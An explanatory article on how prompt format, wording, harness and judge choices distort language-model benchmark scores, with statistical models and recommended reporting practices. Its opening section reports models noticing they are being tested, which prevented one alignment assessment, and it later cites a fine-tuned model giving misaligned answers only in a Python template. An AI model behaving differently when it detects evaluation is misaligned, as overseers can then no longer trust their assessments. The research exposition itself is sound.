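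Some evidence of evaluation awareness comes from models' outputs rather than from probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. The paper's probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. However, the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so differences in layout could have helped the probes tell them apart.

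Changing a model's activations is a more direct test of whether a probe has found something the model uses. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations toward the "evaluation" side, models mentioned being tested more often. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that doing this at a single layer hardly affected the behavior of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

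### Either conclusion from the same models

The wording of a probe's training prompts also matters. One common method compares a model's activations on prompts that announce a test with its activations on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Two earlier studies used this method to examine whether larger models are more aware of tests, and reached opposite conclusions.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with the same task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher could have concluded that the score rises with model size or that it falls, depending on the wording they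 chose.

Correlations over four models are usually unreliable, but random variation in the choice of questions does not explain this range. Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the questions, and each pair's trend stayed largely the same. Two other model families also produced both positive and negative trends.

Noël found another weakness in the test set, which Nguyen and colleagues had also used. A classifier that only counted words could identify the test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues had checked only two simple cues, prompt length and special characters, which gave AUROCs of 0.584 and 0.598. The word counter had an advantage over the probe because it trained on labelled prompts from the test set. Even so, its score makes success on this set weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

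### What one score contains

A simple model of a test score helps to show why one prompt is not enough:

score = overall average + model's ability + format effect + model-by-format interaction + question noise

The format effect is how much a format helps or hurts all models equally, and the interaction is how much it helps or hurts one model in particular. The MMLU test described in the first section showed an interaction, because GPT-3.5 did better with JSON than with Markdown, while a version of GPT-4 did better with Markdown.

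When two models answer the same questions in the same format, the format effect cancels out of the comparison, but the interaction does not. The variance of the difference between their scores is roughly

2σ² / F + τ² / N

Here F is the number of formats, N the number of questions, σ the standard deviation of the interaction, and τ the standard deviation of the two models' difference on a single question. Adding questions shrinks only the second term, so a test with a million questions in one format still has the full error from the interaction.

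Suppose σ is 3 points. With one format, the interaction adds an error of √2 × 3 = 4.2 points to the comparison. With ten independent formats, it adds 4.2 / √10 = 1.3 points. Even with no question noise, a lead would have to exceed 8.3 points to be significant at the 95% level with one format, compared with 2.6 points with ten. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses the same calculation for benchmarks graded by language models, and calls running more items "futile" against this kind of error.

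The next table adds question noise for two equally accurate models that disagree on 20% of the questions. It uses the slightly pessimistic assumption that repeating a question in another format does not reduce this noise.

| Design | Answers per model | Error from questions | Error from interaction | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one format | 500 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 points |
| 5,000 questions, one format | 5,000 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
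| 500 questions, each in ten formats | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 questions, 500 in each of ten formats | 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Asking ten times as many questions in one format barely improves the comparison. Spreading the same 5,000 questions over ten formats cuts the error to about a third and takes almost no extra computation. But each question then appears in only one format, so evaluators cannot tell which answers change with the format. To find that out as well, they could ask a few hundred of the questions in every format.

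The formats also have to differ enough from each other, because ten prompts that vary only in the separator may all favor the same model. If the interactions of any two formats have a correlation of 0.5, using ten formats instead of one reduces the error only from 4.2 to 3.1 points.

In Noël's measurements, the interaction between model and wording had 13.4 times the variance of the interaction between model and question. A comparison with one pair of wordings had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine pairs of wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as Noël measured on Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough.

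### How large is the interaction?

Benchmarks of ordinary skills are usually more reliable than these probes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that average accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. The wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average, and the choice of questions for about 80%, so in that case adding questions would reduce the uncertainty more than adding wordings.

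When models work as agents, the choice of harness can change how they compare. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which alone adds an error of about 5 points when comparing two models in one harness. The leaderboard's error margins separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. Wider margins that accounted for the harness and the choice of tasks clearly separated none of the pairs.

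The 3.5-point interaction can't be attributed to serialization alone, because harnesses also differ in tools, instructions and limits. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which choices matter before spending the full budget. For example, an evaluator could run three models on 50 questions in five formats, which takes 750 answers, and then decide whether to add questions or formats.

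### Changing only the format

Measuring the effect of format requires holding everything else constant. The best way to do this is a paired design, in which the same model answers the same questions in each format.

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions in JSON and in Markdown. It gets 60 right only in JSON and 45 right only in Markdown. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher in JSON, with a standard error of about 1.0 points. If each format had its own set of 1,000 questions and accuracy were near 80%, the standard error would be 1.8 points, because one set could be harder than the other.

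The paired design also shows that 105 answers, or 10.5%, changed between right and wrong. Some would have changed anyway, since a model's output can vary between runs even when it always picks the most probable token, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. The evaluator should therefore also run one format twice. If 7% of the answers change between two identical runs, most of the 10.5% is unrelated to format. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that a test with one run per prompt cannot measure this noise, and uses three runs per prompt. Romanou and colleagues, who ran each prompt only once, treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

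If the effect of a format might depend on another factor, the evaluation should vary both, as Devbunova did with layout and context. The experiment on row and column order also varied the shape of the table. If it had included only tall tables, row-by-row text would have looked better for tables of every shape.

A round-trip check can confirm that two formats contain the same data. Software writes the data in each format, reads it back and compares the result with the original:

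```
for fmt in formats:
    assert read(write(table, fmt), fmt) == table
```

A round-trip check reads the serialized data back and compares it with the original. The check fails if the CSV reader turns the part code 0071 into the number 71. It also catches missing rows, blank cells that shift later values, and labels that the software drops. But a writer and a reader from the same library may share a mistake, so an independently written reader is better. The check should also cover the finished prompt, because a faulty chat template can change correctly serialized text.

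Noël's software requires the task text to match byte for byte in every version, a rule Noël added after corrupted line endings changed a result during the project.

If the prompts pass the check, a program can recover the data from either format. One format may still make the data easier to find, and a format test is supposed to measure that difference. It is a problem if only one version contains information beyond the data, such as an extra instruction or a sample answer. The YAML prompt lacked both.

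No program can recover the original question from a reworded one, so a person or a model has to check that the meaning is the same. Romanou and colleagues had a language model examine 100 samples of each change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled 35 samples each for the changes most likely to alter the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

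### Scoring the answer and the layout separately

Scoring can create an apparent format effect that doesn't come from the model. Messing's MMLU test originally had a fifth prompt, which did not ask for a letter and drew longer replies, many of which the software cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%. Messing left out the fifth prompt because it changed the answer format as well as the wording.

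The safest approach is to record separately whether each reply's answer is correct, however the model wrote it, and whether the reply follows the required format. A correct answer inside an unwanted code fence then fails only the format check. Every format also needs a token limit high enough for the model to finish.

If another program has to use the replies, the evaluator should also report what share of them were both correct and readable by that program. Adding the separate failure rates could count a reply twice if it was both wrong and unreadable.

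A second language model can recognize correct answers in many styles, but it also makes errors. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5%. For a rating with no clear right answer, using more judges would therefore reduce uncertainty more than using more prompt wordings.

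The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring every model by the same criteria and comparing the automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

### The average, the worst case or the deployed system

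Which score to report depends on the decision it is for.

| Question | Score to report |
|---|---|
| Which model is generally better at this task? | average over formats |
| How well will it work for people who write poor prompts? | a low percentile, such as the 5th |
| Could it do something dangerous in some format? | the most dangerous result found |
| How well will our own system work? | the deployed harness alone |

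In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions. They made an early case for using different measures for people who compare models and people who build products. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, applies this idea by reporting each model's average score over several prompts, its best score, and a combination of the two.

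Averaging results across formats can hide a rare but serious failure. The fine-tuned GPT-4o described earlier gave misaligned answers 22% of the time in a Python template and almost never without it. If an evaluator averaged that template with nine ordinary formats, the result would be about 2%. The worst result across formats is more useful for safety than the average, provided the evaluator includes unusual formats.

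Extreme scores are also more vulnerable to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in all ten formats, and the evaluator tests each format on a different sample of 500 questions. The highest score will still be about 6 points above the lowest on average, and testing more formats will widen the gap. The spread across 300 formats is therefore not comparable with the spread across ten. One solution is to find the best and worst formats on half of the questions and measure the gap on the other half.

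A company that has already settled on a harness can ignore the formats it will never use. It wants its evaluation to include the interaction between model and format, because a model that does unusually well in its harness is the better choice. But the result applies only to that harness and may change after an update.

A useful report gives the score for every format as well as the summary, so readers can calculate the measure they need. It should also state how many answers changed in each direction, how many changed between identical runs, and what share of replies were unreadable. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings. Without the exact template, another team cannot tell whether a different score comes from the model or the prompt.

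### Estimating 100 formats from a few answers

Testing many formats need not take much more computation than testing one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates a model's score in every format from its answers to a small share of the question-format combinations.

In a full test of 100 templates on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a model would have to give 1.4 million answers. PromptEval needs about 28,000, as many as two ordinary runs. It works like this:

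1. The software chooses pairs of template and question so that every template gets about the same number of questions, and every question appears in about the same number of templates.
2. The model answers only those pairs.
3. A statistical model estimates how helpful each template is, θ, and how hard each question is, β. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).
4. For each template, the software combines the observed answers with predictions for the missing ones.

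If θ − β is 1, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 73%. It falls to 62% for the same question with a template whose θ is 0.5 lower. The calculation accounts for question difficulty, so a template that happened to get hard questions is not at a disadvantage. More advanced versions also use the template's text, so that results from one template can inform the estimates for similar ones. The calculation takes a few seconds on a laptop.

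The result is a distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th for users without such skills. The median is the easiest to estimate, while estimating the extremes takes more model answers. Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread searches only for the best and worst formats.

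To check the method, Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models with all 100 templates. Averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, the differences between templates were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models. No group of templates worked best for all models, which again suggests an interaction between template and model.

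PromptEval's formula assumes that a good template improves the odds on every question by the same factor, which is a limitation for structured data. Row-by-row text, for example, helped small models with tall tables and hurt them with wide ones. The formula would average these effects into a single number, and the result might show no difference. An evaluator can avoid this by analysing tall and wide tables separately, but must then collect answers for each group. PromptEval also cannot list the answers that change with the format, because it predicts most of them.

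The median still depends on which templates the evaluator chooses. If half of the 100 templates are formats that nobody uses, the median doesn't describe conditions found in practice.

### Is one fixed format fair?

One could object that separating format from ability is unnecessary because everyone knows the format in advance, and developers can train their models on it, just as students practise with past exam papers. A fixed format is also cheap and keeps scores comparable over the years.

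Training on a format can remove much of its effect, as retraining did for the table system GRAB. In a contest with published rules, adapting to the format is part of the task, so a win that depends on it is fair.

People usually use a benchmark to predict how a model will do on similar tasks in other formats, not only to rank models. A model trained on one format may do worse in others, in which case its high score is misleading. Some developers also tune their models more than others, and nobody goes back to tune an older open model for a new benchmark.

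A single format is also easier to exploit. If scores vary across formats with a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer can gain 4.6 points on average by trying ten formats and reporting the best score, without improving the model. A fixed format prevents this only if the benchmark specifies every detail, and most benchmarks leave some choices open.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how much those open choices matter. It compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the number of examples, the sampling settings and the scoring method. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped ranks under some combination of settings. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, all six possible rankings occurred. With up to 48 combinations and about 300 questions per benchmark, some of these reversals are probably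 due to chance, especially between models with similar scores.

They also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three common evaluation programs with nominally the same settings. The scores differed by 22 points on TruthfulQA and 23 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, so a benchmark's name alone does not fully specify the test. Much of the difference may come from scoring, because the programs compared different kinds of answers.

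Averaging over prompts reduces the gain from cherry-picking. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain on a chatbot leaderboard by entering 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best, as happened with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. The expected gain would be 41 Elo points, the leaderboard's unit of strength, if a language model judged with a single prompt, but only 7 points with five prompts and three judges.

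Another response to the objection is to let each model have its own best prompt, which makes sense when the goal is to find out what a model can do at all. The International Network accepts different prompts for this purpose but warns against choosing a prompt on the questions that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. If a benchmark has 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final test, so a score of 80% would have a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points. For a fair comparison, each model should also get a similar amount of tuning.

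### What evaluators did in 2026

Official guidance moved toward better statistics in 2026, though it mostly addressed questions rather than formats. In January, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A month later, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separated two measures that a single score often conflates. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions, and has wider error margins. NIST analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and noted that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

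The same distinction applies to formats. A score in one format is exact enough for that format, but a claim about the model in general has to allow for untested formats. The International Network's July guidance covers prompt tuning, error margins and logging, and recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk, but it does not require evaluators to report how much scores vary across formats.

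Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none reported how much of its uncertainty came from prompts. For several leading ones, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, the error margins were based only on repeated attempts at the same tasks. OpenAI used the same method in its 2025 GPT-5 system card and warned that the margins could be too narrow.

Some evaluators have published results for more than one setup. ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's scores both with and without preserved reasoning, which showed that the harness changed the score by 45 points. Romanou and colleagues released their altered prompts as an extension of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, so evaluators who already use it can test a model on altered prompts without writing their own.
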